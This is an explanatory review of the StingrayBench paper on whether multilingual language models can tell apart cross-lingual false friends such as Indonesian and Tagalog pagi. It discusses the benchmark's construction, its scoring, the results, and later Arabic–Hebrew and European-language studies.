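# "Thank You, Stingray": Samuel Cahyawijaya and co-authors on language models and false friends

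## What are false friends, and how did the paper turn them into a test?

*Selamat pagi* is Indonesian for "good morning". To a speaker of Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, it looks like "thank you, stingray", because *pagi* means "stingray" in Tagalog and *selamat* is one letter away from *salamat*, "thank you". Words like *pagi* are called false friends because they have the same or nearly the same spelling in two languages but different meanings. English *gift* and German *Gift*, "poison", are another pair.

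False friends have long troubled translators and language learners, and they can also be used to examine large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, and a multilingual model trains on text in many languages. Its training text will include *pagi* in Indonesian sentences about the morning and, probably much less often, in Tagalog sentences about a fish, with the same spelling in both.

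In *Thank You, Stingray*, Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether multilingual language models can distinguish the meanings of false friends. They built StingrayBench, a collection of 705 entries in four language pairs, and used it to test a range of models then in use. They concluded, in the paper's subtitle, that "Multilingual Large Language Models Can Not (Yet) Disambiguate Cross-Lingual Word Sense".

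The seven authors are Samuel Cahyawijaya of Cohere, a company that develops language models; Ruochen Zhang of Brown University; Holy Lovenia of SeaCrowd, a research community for Southeast Asian languages; Jan Christian Blaise Cruz and Alham Fikri Aji of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence; Elisa Gilbert of the University of Tübingen; and Hiroki Nomoto of Tokyo University of Foreign Studies. Nomoto had earlier found that ChatGPT often answers Malay questions in Indonesian. They posted the paper online in October 2024. The final version of *Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a companion volume to the conference of the Nations of the Americas Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

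### False friends, cognates and word senses

In the paper's vocabulary, the opposite of a false friend is a true cognate, which is a word with the same or nearly the same form and the same meaning in two languages, such as English *arm* and German *Arm*. This use of "cognate" is narrower and in some ways looser than that of historical linguists, for whom cognates are words that descend from a common ancestor, whatever they mean today. The evidence for shared descent is a regular correspondence between sounds. For example, Malay *r* matches Tagalog *g* in *baru* and *bago*, which both mean "new", and in Malay *bibir*, "lip", and Tagalog *bibig*, "mouth". Historical linguists count *bibir* and *bibig* as cognates, but the pair would not count as a true cognate in the paper's sense because the meanings differ.

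Even words with shared ancestry can be false friends. Hebrew *lehem*, "bread", and Arabic *lahm*, "meat", come from the same Semitic root, as Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026) point out in *When Similar Means Different*. Other false friends arose through borrowing. Indonesian took *polisi*, "police", from Dutch *politie*, while Malay took *polisi*, "policy", from English. In their instructions to annotators, Cahyawijaya and colleagues define true cognates and false friends by spelling and meaning, without regard to origin. A word that two languages both borrowed from a third could therefore pass as a true cognate. Liang and colleagues, who built a similar test for Arabic and Hebrew, put such words (*sushi*, for instance) in a separate category. The simpler scheme seems reasonable for a test of meaning, since a word's history does not affect whether a sentence containing it makes sense today.

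The ability under test belongs to a much older problem, word sense disambiguation: working out which of a word's meanings a writer intends in a given context. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, give the standard formulation. Take a word *w* in a context *c*, and a dictionary's list of its possible senses, *S(w)*. The task is to pick the sense that is most probable given the word and the context:

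$$s^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{s_i \in S(w)} P(s_i \mid w, c)$$

The list for English *bed* would include the piece of furniture and the bottom of a river, and the nearby words usually show which one is meant.

False friends differ in that they are ambiguous only to a person or model that knows both languages. *Pagi* means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog, and neither language uses it for both. A reader has to use the language of the sentence to settle the meaning before judging whether the rest of the sentence fits.

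### Why the authors wanted a new test

Cahyawijaya and colleagues argue that most of the many multilingual tests available in 2024 take a task already used in English and run it in other languages, and that many consist of translated English material. These tests measure how well a model's general skills carry over, but they only indirectly test whether the model has the right meaning for a given word. In one such task, sorting news articles by topic, a model could well file a Malay article under politics whether it took *polisi* to mean "police" or "policy".

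The closest existing task was Word-in-Context. In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) took pairs of English sentences containing the same noun or verb and asked whether the word has the same meaning in both. The answer is no for the bed of a river and the bed someone sleeps in, and yes for a two-hour window of clear weather and a window of time for catching thieves. Human annotators without a dictionary got 80% right on average, while random guessing would get 50%.

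That task is hard partly for a reason that has little to do with understanding words. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model receives no list of senses, so it has no indication of how fine a distinction the question calls for. In their example, two sentences use the word *club*, and the human label was "same meaning" because both clubs are organised groups. A model distinguished a social club from a decision-making body and answered "different", which was defensible but didn't match the label. Supplying the candidate senses raised average accuracy in every setting they compared.

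False friends mostly avoid this trouble, because people can tell meanings as different as "morning" and "stingray" apart without guidance on granularity. StingrayBench also pairs a sentence in one language with its counterpart in another, with the same word in both, whereas Word-in-Context and its first extension to other languages always compare two uses within a single language.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues call their benchmark the first for cross-lingual sense disambiguation in large language models. The claim would be false without the limit to large language models because, as Zhou and colleagues note, Martelli and co-authors had already published a multilingual version of Word-in-Context in 2021 that covers meanings both within and between languages. Computational linguists had also studied false friends before, though they mostly tried to collect them or detect them automatically. Cahyawijaya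 and colleagues say there has been little work on false friends because it requires people who are proficient in two languages.

### Building StingrayBench

The four pairs are English–German, Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog and Chinese–Japanese. The authors treat English, Indonesian and Chinese as the higher-resource languages in their pairs, meaning that more text is available for training models. The pairs vary somewhat in how similar their languages are. Indonesian and Malay share most of their grammar and a lot of vocabulary. Indonesian and Tagalog are more distantly related, and Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but share many written characters.

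Native speakers of the seven languages first listed words shared by the two languages in each pair, along with their meanings. They drew on Wiktionary's lists of false friends and on two dictionaries of Malay and Indonesian, one published in Yogyakarta in 2015 and the other in Bangi, Malaysia, in 2016. Some words in these sources turned out not to be false friends, and the team removed them.

How alike two words had to look depended on the pair:

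- For Indonesian–Malay the spelling had to match exactly, which is easy to satisfy because the languages are so close.
- For Indonesian–Tagalog one letter could differ, as in *aku* and *ako*, both "I".
- For English–German a difference in capitals was acceptable, since German capitalises all its nouns.
- For Chinese–Japanese the characters could differ if they had developed from the same original. The word for "library" is 图书馆 in simplified Chinese and 図書館 in Japanese.

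So "written the same" means something slightly different in each pair, and the Chinese and Japanese forms give a model more of a visual clue than *polisi* does.

The annotators, one for each language, then sorted the words into false friends and true cognates and wrote sentences for them. For a true cognate, the two annotators agreed on an English sentence, and each translated it into their own language. One example in their guidelines is "That apple has many caterpillars", which is correctly translated as *Apel itu banyak ulat* in Indonesian and *Epal itu ada banyak ulat* in Malay. The shared word has to be *ulat*, "caterpillar", or *banyak*, "many", because *apel* and *epal* would fail the exact-match rule.

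False friends took an extra step. The Indonesian annotator wrote a normal sentence containing *pagi*, *Pagi ini saya begitu senang*, and translated it into English as "This morning, I feel so happy". The Tagalog annotator translated that as *Ako ay masaya ngayong umaga*, using *umaga*, the Tagalog word for "morning", and then replaced *umaga* with *pagi* to get *Ako ay masaya ngayong pagi*. The authors translate the result as "Today's stingray, I feel happy". Each entry pairs the correct Indonesian sentence with the altered Tagalog one, which is grammatical but makes no sense.

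A reader who gives *pagi* its Indonesian meaning in the Tagalog sentence will read it as "I feel happy this morning", which seems fine. The reader can spot the mistake only by knowing what the word means in Tagalog.

Most false friends have two entries. The paper describes them briefly, as "one correct and one incorrect usage", which probably means that the annotators ran the procedure once from each language. The second entry for *pagi* would start from a Tagalog sentence about a stingray, and its Indonesian counterpart would wrongly use *pagi* instead of *pari*, the Indonesian word for stingray. Liang and colleagues work in both directions this way and get two questions from every Arabic–Hebrew false friend.

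Some words allow only one entry because their meanings in the two languages partly overlap. *Pelatih* means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay, but in Malay it can also mean "trainee". A sentence that uses it to mean "trainer" is correct in both languages, so only a sentence that uses it to mean "trainee", which is correct only in Malay, can distinguish the two languages.

Cases like this also show a weakness in the method. Replacing *umaga* with *pagi* makes a sentence absurd, but putting *pelatih* in an Indonesian sentence about a trainee may produce an ordinary sentence about a trainer. "The trainee arrived late" and "the trainer arrived late" are equally sensible. The second is wrong only as a translation, and a model given it without the original can't detect the error. The guidelines instruct annotators to make the result semantically odd, which should have kept many such sentences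 out. Readers who don't know the seven languages can't easily judge how many remain.

The finished set has the following make-up.

| Language pair | True cognates | False friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 98 | 98 | 196 |
| Indonesian–Malay | 52 | 134 | 186 |
| Indonesian–Tagalog | 58 | 100 | 158 |
| Chinese–Japanese | 51 | 114 | 165 |
| All pairs | 259 | 446 | 705 |

Each false friend has at most two entries, so the 446 entries come from at least 223 different words, and the Indonesian–Tagalog part may cover as few as 50.

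That is small, as Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge. They blame the limited supply of suitable words and the difficulty of finding annotators, and they asked the models two kinds of question partly to get more measurements from the same material. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a gap of a few points between two models on a single language pair means very little.

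The authors don't report how often independent annotators agreed on the labels or how well people score on the finished questions. When Liang and colleagues had a second linguist check 149 of their true cognates and false friends, the two annotators agreed on 85%. In 22 of the 23 disagreements, one of them thought the pair belonged in the opposite class. Arabic and Hebrew may be harder to judge than English and German, but some labels in StingrayBench are probably still open to dispute. Without a human score, readers can't tell whether a perfect result is possible.

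### The two tasks

The authors turned each entry into two kinds of questions, all in English. They consider English neutral for three of the language pairs but concede that it is not neutral for English–German.

The first is the semantic appropriateness task. A model must answer "Which sentence is more semantically appropriate?" by choosing the sentence in one language, the sentence in the other, or both. One of the paper's samples pairs *Ich habe einen Arm* with "I have an Arm". *Arm* is a true cognate, so the right answer is both. For the *pagi* entry, the right answer would be only the Indonesian sentence about a happy morning, not the altered Tagalog one. Random guessing would give an accuracy of one third.

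In the usage correction task, a model judges whether a specified word is used correctly in a single sentence. In the paper's example, *Ako ay masaya ngayong pagi*, the word is *pagi*. The right answer is no, because *pagi* means "stingray" in Tagalog and the sentence needs *umaga*. The model only has to answer yes or no, not supply the correction, so chance accuracy is 50%. The authors expected this task to be the easier of the two because it has no distracting third option and the prompt identifies the word to check.

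In both tasks, a model can get every true cognate right by always giving the same answer. Always choosing "both" in the first task would achieve this but get every false friend wrong, and always answering "yes" would do the same for true cognates in the second. True cognates make up a little over a third of the entries, and a high score on them reveals little about a model without its score on false friends. The authors therefore report the two groups separately, and condense the results for each language pair into one score for comprehension and another for bias towards one of the languages.

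The paper does not make clear whether the prompts given to the models named the language of each sentence. The templates in the main text contain only the question and the sentences, but the samples in the appendix add the language in brackets after each sentence, as in "(German)", "(English)" or "(Tagalog)". The authors have released their evaluation code and the data, which is listed on Hugging Face's *StingrayBench* page.

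The language label hardly matters for Tagalog or German sentences, because the surrounding words identify the language. *Ako ay masaya ngayong*, for example, can only be Tagalog. But a short sentence can be correct in both Indonesian and Malay. Suppose a model has to say whether *pelatih* is correct in a sentence that is plainly about a trainee, and nothing in the sentence shows which of the two languages it is in. The answer is no if the label is "(Indonesian)" and yes if it is "(Malay)". Without a label the question has no right answer, so an answer marked wrong would show nothing about the model's grasp of either language.

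## How did the 2024 models do, and do the results support the title?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for the two languages of a pair, because a single average would hide the gap if a model did well in Indonesian and badly in Tagalog. They plotted each model as a point on a chart, the stingray plot, with one language's accuracy on each axis. A model with perfect accuracy in both languages sits in the top right corner, and a model with equal accuracy in both sits on the diagonal.

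### How the two scores work

The cognate comprehension score is the point's distance from the bottom left corner, scaled so that a perfect model gets 1. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the two languages, it is

$$\text{comprehension} = \frac{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The cognate bias score depends on the angle of the line from that corner to the point. Equal accuracies put the point at 45°, so the score measures how far the angle is from 45°:

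$$\text{bias} = \frac{\arctan(a_2/a_1) - 45^\circ}{45^\circ}$$

A negative score means that the model does better in the first language, and a positive one that it does better in the second.

A model that got 90% right in Indonesian and 60% in Tagalog would have a comprehension score of √(0.81 + 0.36)/√2, or about 0.76. The angle would be about 33.7°, giving a bias score of about −0.25, a moderate lean towards Indonesian.

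For a given average accuracy, the comprehension score is higher when a model does better in one language than the other, because squaring gives extra weight to the higher accuracy. A model that gets 75% in both languages has the same average as the lopsided model and no bias, but it scores slightly less, at 0.75. A model that gets 100% in one language and 0% in the other scores 0.71, more than one that gets 70% in both. "Thank You, Stingray" mentions the 0.71 and correctly points out that such a model can only improve by becoming less biased. But a score for understanding both languages should probably penalise lopsidedness, and taking the lower of the two accuracies would have done so.

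The bias score is also easy to misread. The authors describe an extremely biased model as one that does well in one language and close to random in the other. On yes-or-no questions, that means roughly 100% and 50% accuracy, which gives a score of only −0.41. A model scores −1 only if it gets everything wrong in the second language.

How to calculate accuracy for each language is less obvious in the semantic appropriateness task, because every question contains a sentence in both languages. The natural way to divide the false friends is by which sentence is right. For true cognates the right answer is always "both", and the paper doesn't explain how the authors divided these between the languages.

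### What the authors tested and found

The paper lists 34 models, counting each size separately. The smallest had 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of a model's size) and the largest had 70 billion. GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, was the only one on the list available solely through a company's servers. Some models, such as Aya-101, supported all seven languages in the test, while others officially supported one or two.

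Each model had to answer directly, without worked examples. For the open models, Cahyawijaya and co-authors could take the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability. They also had models write their answers, with an added instruction to reply only "Yes or No" or "A, B or C", and then tidied up the replies. For example, they could treat "A and B" as C, the option for both sentences. Some models often failed to follow the instructions, but the paper doesn't give a count of these failures. They matter because an unusable reply doesn't show whether the model understood the word.

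The larger models did very well on true cognates. Aya-23 (35 billion parameters), ChatGLM2, Phi-3 Small, Qwen 2.5, Yi 1.5 (34 billion) and GPT-4o mini all averaged 90% or more on comprehension. The smallest versions of BLOOMZ, mT0 and Qwen 2.5 had low scores and a strong bias towards one language, but the larger versions scored higher and were less biased.

On false friends, most models scored close to chance in most language pairs. The main comparison averages the two tasks, which have chance scores of one third and one half, so chance is about 0.42. Most models did best on English–German, including the two largest Qwen 2.5 models, Yi, Aya-23 and GPT-4o mini. Indonesian–Tagalog scores tended to be higher than Indonesian–Malay ones. Larger models generally did somewhat better, but the authors saw no improvement with size on Indonesian–Malay.

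The authors concluded that most models understand true cognates and that most could not even distinguish the senses of false friends.

### A habit of agreeing

Both conclusions depend on what a model does when it is unsure. In the usage correction task, the two entries for *pagi* give four sentences to judge. The Indonesian sentence about a morning and the Tagalog one about a stingray are correct. In the other two, *pagi* has replaced the right word. The table shows how four imaginary models would score on yes-or-no questions like these, assuming every false friend has both entries.

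| How the model answers | True cognates | False friends in Indonesian | False friends in Tagalog | Comprehension, false friends | Bias, false friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gives every word its Indonesian meaning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | −1 |
| Knows both meanings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

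The larger models in the experiment mostly scored very high on true cognates and near chance on false friends, with little bias on the latter. A model that always answers "yes" would have similar results.

Agreeing with everything can't be the whole explanation. Always choosing "both" in the semantic appropriateness task gets every false friend wrong, so a model that agreed with everything would average only 0.25 on false friends over the two tasks. Random guessing would average 0.42, so a model that scores near 0.42 must be doing something else at least some of the time.

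A model whose averaged score matches a random guesser's may well be detecting some of the errors. Suppose a model detects the misused word in a share *k* of the false-friend entries and accepts every sentence in the rest. It would get (1 + *k*)/2 of the yes-or-no questions right and *k* of the three-way questions. If *k* is two ninths, or 22%, those accuracies are 61% and 22%. Their average is 0.42, the same as a random guesser's, even though the model detected some of the errors and never rejected a correct sentence.

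The list of models that did best on true cognates gives some reason to take this seriously. According to the paper's own table, Phi-3 officially supported only English, and ChatGLM2 and Yi 1.5 only English and Chinese. These models had probably picked up some German, and perhaps some Indonesian, from stray text in their training data. But an average of 90% or more across four language pairs, including Indonesian–Tagalog, is surprising for a model built for English, and it would be unsurprising for one that accepts any sentence in which it sees nothing wrong. Liang and colleagues later found that most of their best model's errors on Arabic–Hebrew false friends were answers of "both". (In both tests "both" was also always the last option, so a preference for the letter C would have the same effect.)

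I think this damages the claim about true cognates more than the one about false friends.

A model could score high there by understanding the words or by accepting every sentence. On false friends, a model that accepts "Today's stingray, I feel happy" as good Tagalog is wrong whatever the reason, but the reason matters for the title because the model could know the right meaning and approve the sentence anyway. The authors could have checked by reporting how often each model said "yes" to correct sentences and to altered ones, or by asking each model what *pagi* meant in the sentence.

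### Do models favour the language with more data?

In their abstract, Cahyawijaya and colleagues write that the models "tend to be biased toward higher-resource languages", wording they kept in the version published in 2025. Other researchers state the claim more strongly in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026), which cites "Thank You, Stingray" as showing that models often pick the higher-resource language's sense of a false friend. Its example is German *Angel*, "fishing rod", which a model with this bias would take to mean an angel.

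The detailed results are much more mixed. On true cognates, the largest mT0 model and Cendol mT5 XL did lean strongly towards English, Indonesian and Chinese, but Llama 3, BLOOMZ and the smallest mT0 model leaned strongly the other way. The authors say they don't know why models of different sizes in the same family lean in different directions. Their main chart of bias scores leaves out the plus and minus signs, so it shows how far each model leans but not towards which language.

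True cognates have the same meaning in both languages, so bias on them can't show a preference for one language's meaning. In the usage correction task, the right answer for a true cognate is always "yes", so a bias score shows only that the model answers "yes" more often in one language. BLOOMZ officially supported English, Chinese and Indonesian, but none of the four languages it was biased towards. Perhaps it accepted more sentences in those four because it was too weak in them to find fault.

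A preference for the higher-resource language's meaning should show up on false friends. A model that read *pagi* as "morning" in both languages would get the Indonesian usage questions right and the Tagalog ones wrong, for a bias score of −1. "Thank You, Stingray" reports low bias on false friends for all the models. This is evidence against the models consistently imposing the higher-resource language's meaning on the other language, but it doesn't prove that they treat the languages fairly, since random guessing also produces low bias.

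The English–German result is better evidence that training data matters. The authors attribute it to the models being trained mainly on English, which is plausible, though the English prompts may also have helped. The comparison between language pairs suggests that models handle false friends better in languages they have seen more of, but it doesn't show which meaning they choose when they get one wrong.

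### Why was Indonesian–Malay so hard?

Malay usually has more text available than Tagalog, so more data can't explain why the models did better on Indonesian–Tagalog than on Indonesian–Malay. Malay makes up 0.21% of mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, and Tagalog makes up 0.03%. The gap is smaller in the training data for Google's PaLM model, which included 212 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Malay and 175 million of Tagalog.

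Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest that the similarity between Indonesian and Malay is the cause. The two languages share so much vocabulary and grammar that a model has few clues about which one it is reading, and therefore which meaning applies. Nomoto's earlier finding that ChatGPT answers Malay questions in Indonesian fits this explanation. The authors first present the explanation as a hypothesis, but a few sentences later they "conclude" that false friends are significantly harder in very similar languages.

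That is too strong, because Cahyawijaya and co-authors also allowed a one-letter difference in spelling for Indonesian–Tagalog but not for Indonesian–Malay. A different letter is a clue to which language the word comes from, so some of the Tagalog questions may have been easier because of spelling alone. They could test this by rescoring the Indonesian–Tagalog part with only the exact matches, though that would leave fewer than 100 entries.

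Faulty questions, of the kind *pelatih* can produce, are another possible explanation. If the Indonesian–Malay part has more of them, its scores would be lower and wouldn't rise with model size, because these questions contain no error for a larger model to find.

Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia (2026) found some support for the similarity hypothesis in *False Friends or Cognates?*. They tested models on Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, and results tended to be worse for the more closely related pairs. Cahyawijaya and co-authors may therefore well be right about Indonesian and Malay. But similarity can't be the only factor, because English and German are related, yet the 2024 models did best on that pair, ahead of the unrelated Chinese and Japanese.

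### Limits of the experiment

StingrayBench is small enough that chance can shift a model's score on one language pair by about 10 points, and chance affects the difference between its scores on two pairs even more. If a model scores near 50% on both the 134 Indonesian–Malay entries and the 100 Indonesian–Tagalog entries, the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

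The models all answered the same questions, so finding the same gap in many of them is weaker evidence than it may seem. A batch of unusually hard or badly labelled Malay sentences would lower all their scores.

The authors added the second task partly to make up for the dataset's small size. It reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording, but it adds no new words, so it can't show whether the results would hold for other false friends. The authors suggest Slovene–Croatian and Spanish–Portuguese for later work, and Vázquez Abuín and colleagues have since covered Spanish–Portuguese.

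The title's "can not" also goes beyond what the authors measured. They asked every question in English and required an immediate answer, so no model could translate the sentence or reason through it first. A model that wrote out a translation of *Ako ay masaya ngayong pagi* might have noticed the word for stingray. GPT-4o mini was also the only OpenAI model in the experiment, although the larger GPT-4o was already available.

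The results support the claim that most of these models, when answering immediately, did not reliably tell misused false friends from correctly used ones. They also give some support to the "yet" in the title, since scores on most language pairs rose with model size.

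## Do newer models still fail on false friends?

The models that Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested in 2024 are now several generations old, and the best evidence about their successors comes from a different pair of languages, Arabic and Hebrew. Liang and colleagues adapted the StingrayBench design to this pair in a test called SemCog Bench and ran it on 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026. The strongest recent models did much better on false friends than the older GPT-4o, but the best still got about two in five questions wrong.

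### The Arabic–Hebrew test

SemCog Bench has 1,858 word pairs, of which 858 are true cognates, 364 are false friends and 636 are loanwords. One of the false friends is the pair Arabic *kharif* ("autumn") and Hebrew *horef* ("winter").

In the first task, cognate identification, a model is given the two words, with or without a sentence for each, and assigns them to one of the three classes. The second task, semantic disambiguation, closely follows StingrayBench's choice between one sentence, the other or both. "Both" is the right answer for loanwords as well as true cognates.

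An annotator altered the false-friend sentences as in StingrayBench, for example by putting *kharif* in an Arabic sentence where the word for winter belonged. The task has 2,222 questions, 728 of them on false friends. A model's false-friend score varies by chance by only about four or five points, roughly half as much as on one language pair in StingrayBench.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original sentences, and an annotator kept 95.5% of them unchanged. Liang and colleagues left the Gemini models out of the test so that Gemini would not be judging its own sentences, but they included Gemma, Google's family of open models, which may have had a slight advantage.

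The labels are a bigger worry. The two annotators agreed on 85% of them, but each accepted nearly nine in ten of the labels proposed, and two people accepting labels at random at those rates would agree 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.32. Liang and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which works better for such lopsided answers and was 0.80. Some of the words labelled false friends may still share a meaning, in which case "both" could be a fair answer.

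Some altered sentences may also make perfect sense, as with *pelatih* in StingrayBench. For example, "the autumn was cold" is as sensible as "the winter was cold". Liang and colleagues describe checking the original sentences but not the altered ones, and they give no human score.

### What the models got right and wrong

The table gives accuracy on the sentence task for seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the true-cognate scores, shows what each model would score on false friends if it never noticed a misused word, rejected a sentence as often as it did for true cognates, and picked the right one half the time.

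| Model | True cognates | False friends | False friends, if it never noticed the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 90.7% | 58.0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 57.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5% | 50.8% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 80.1% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 87.8% | 6.3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.0% | 50.1% | 42% |

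GPT-4o was not guessing at random, although its 35.6% on false friends is close to the one third that guessing would give. A random guesser would also get only a third of the true cognates right, and GPT-4o got nearly all of them. Because it rarely rejected a good sentence, most of its correct answers on false friends must come from detecting the error. Llama 3.3 and the small Qwen3 model show no sign of detecting the errors.

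GPT-5.4 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on false friends but six points lower on true cognates. Some of the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being more likely to reject sentences, but that can't account for most of it. This comparison is the clearest evidence of progress because both models answered identical questions.

When Gemma 4 got false friends wrong, it mostly answered "both". The published prompt lists "both" as option C, but a preference for that letter can't explain the errors, because Liang and colleagues shuffled the answers in the test itself. The scores of DictaLM 2.0, a model built for Hebrew, confirm the shuffling. It got about a third of the questions right in every class, exactly as a model that always gave the same letter would. So Gemma's errors were mostly failures to detect that anything was wrong, reflecting the tendency to agree hinted at in the 2024 results.

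DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, rarely answered "both". A model that always picked one of the two sentences at random would get half of the false friends right, so DeepSeek's 50.1% is weak evidence that it understood the words. The question, "Which sentence is semantically appropriate?", may have led it to pick a single sentence.

The test settings may also have affected the scores. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 20 tokens wherever a model's interface allowed it, and they don't say whether the models' reasoning modes were on. A model that reasons first could reach that limit before it answers. That would lower scores on both true cognates and false friends, so it doesn't fit DeepSeek's results well. It better fits the results of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model designed to reason before answering, which got 47.0% of true cognates and 12.2% of false friends right.

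### Context, size and script

Given word pairs without sentences, even the strong models tended to treat similar words as cognates. When Liang and colleagues removed the loanwords and asked only whether a pair was a true cognate or a false friend, Qwen3.6-Plus got 76.7% right, compared with the 70.2% it would have scored by calling every pair a true cognate. It recognised 35.7% of the false friends. FastText, an older method that compares numerical representations of words, recognised 61.5% but was much worse on true cognates.

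Adding a sentence for each word helped the stronger models considerably. In the version with all three classes, GPT-5.4 rose from 81.9% to 92.0%. Liang and colleagues don't give a separate false-friend score for identification with sentences, but even if all the remaining errors were on false friends, GPT-5.4 would have identified at least 59% of them, up from 47.0% without the sentences. The sentences used each word correctly, and Gemini was instructed to make the difference in meaning clear. Using context to find a word's meaning is probably easier than noticing that a word doesn't belong.

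Context didn't help every model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 lost 13 points when the sentences were added, and the older Gemma 2 lost seven.

The results for model size are harder to interpret because they use overall accuracy, and "both" is the right answer to two thirds of the questions. On the sentence task, Qwen2.5 generally improved with size, while Qwen3 did best at 8 billion parameters and dropped sharply at 14 billion. But a model that always answered "both" would score 67%, more than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 60% and got almost every false friend wrong. Overall accuracy can therefore rise or fall with size even if models handle false friends equally well.

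Changing the script had a much larger effect. Arabic and Hebrew writers usually leave out short vowels. Liang and colleagues tried adding marks for them, and also tried writing the sentences in phonetic symbols or Latin letters. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on the sentence task fell from 79.0% to 33.1% with the vowel marks and to 24.3% in Latin letters. The fall with vowel marks is surprising because they should make a text less ambiguous. Automatic tools added the marks and may have made mistakes, but a fall of that size suggests that the models depend heavily on text looking the way it usually does.

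In ordinary script, Gemma 4 had little preference between the languages. It was right on 223 of the 364 questions where only the Hebrew sentence made sense, and on about 199 of the 364 where only the Arabic one did. With vowel marks, it strongly favoured Hebrew. It got 315 of the Hebrew questions right, but also chose the Hebrew sentence in 204 of the Arabic ones.

### Identical words in European languages

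Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) studied older and smaller models in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*. Their study helps to separate models' knowledge of words from their reliance on spelling. They paired English with Spanish, French and German, and tested BLOOMZ, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

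First they showed each model two words, named the languages, and asked whether the words meant the same. The prompt included eight worked examples. Mistral, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 recognised 94% to 99% of cognates but only 25% to 37% of false friends, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 recognised 55% of false friends. BLOOMZ got 90% of them right, but only because it answered "False" to nearly everything, including most of the cognates.

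The gap between cognates and false friends was wider when the two words were spelled identically. Mistral and the three Llama models got all of these cognates right but no more than 9% of the false friends, so they nearly always answered as if the words had the same meaning. They did far better on false friends with slightly different spellings, such as English *blank* and Spanish *blanco*.

Tanwar and colleagues then asked models directly what words meant. For Spanish *embarazada*, "pregnant", a model had to choose between the right definition and one for English *embarrassed*. Average accuracy across all word types ranged from 48% for Llama 2 to 65% for Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 50%. False friends were about as hard as other words.

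Tanwar and colleagues tested whether the models used this knowledge in the first task by comparing the entropy, or unpredictability, of that task's results, *H(Y)*, with the entropy that remained once they knew how the model had done on the definitions, *H(Y|X)*. For Llama 3.1 on English and Spanish, *H(Y)* was 0.6972 and *H(Y|X)* was 0.6960, so the definition results were almost no help in predicting the other answers. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on spelling. That fits the results for identical words, but the entropy comparison adds little support, because if a model often guesses between definitions, it is hard to tell from its answers which words it knows.

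The third task put false friends in sentences. *Balón*, a Spanish word for a ball, replaced *balloon* in English sentences such as "She bought a colorful *balón* for her child". The model had to identify the word's language, give its meaning, and say whether the sentence made sense. People had to interpret the free-text answers, so Tanwar and colleagues used only Llama 3.1.

They counted the model as successful when it used the context to recover the intended meaning, here "balloon". Llama 3.1 did so for 70% of the Spanish, French and German words in English sentences, but for only 34% of the English words in foreign sentences. StingrayBench rewards nearly the opposite behaviour. A reader who silently corrects *balón* to *balloon* will probably approve the sentence, and Llama 3.1 judged 92% of the sentences it had corrected to be meaningful. The same kind of correction may explain some of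 the "both" answers in the later tests. But it can't explain why Llama 3.1 also approved 76% of the sentences in which it had kept the wrong meaning.

This task also gives more direct evidence of a preference for English than StingrayBench's bias scores do. Llama 3.1 gave foreign words in English sentences the meaning of their English counterparts 60% to 69% of the time, and it gave English words in foreign sentences their English meaning 62% of the time. A preference for English fits both results, whereas following the context would explain only the first and following the word's own language would explain only the second. However, both results come from a single small model released in 2024.

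### Word senses within one language

Newer models are very good at choosing between the senses of a word in English. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) surveys research up to about the time of GPT-4o. GPT-4o roughly matched the best specialised systems, but a human annotator did better, scoring 91.3 out of 100. On a set of especially difficult cases, GPT-4o scored only 45.6. Navigli found that models tended to choose common senses and miss rarer ones. This matters for false friends because "stingray" is in effect a rare sense of *pagi* to a model trained on far more Indonesian than Tagalog.

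Later results have made the comparison with specialised systems out of date. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models marked words in context, each with a list of its dictionary senses. GPT-5.5 chose the correct sense 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, compared with 85.2% for the best existing specialised system.

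Much of the apparent improvement came from correcting the answer key. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored only 85.4% against the original labels. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review labels that conflicted with GPT-5.5's output. This favours language models somewhat, but the best model led by six points even on the labels from before this review. SemCog Bench and StingrayBench have not been corrected in a comparable way, so their scores may understate what the models can do.

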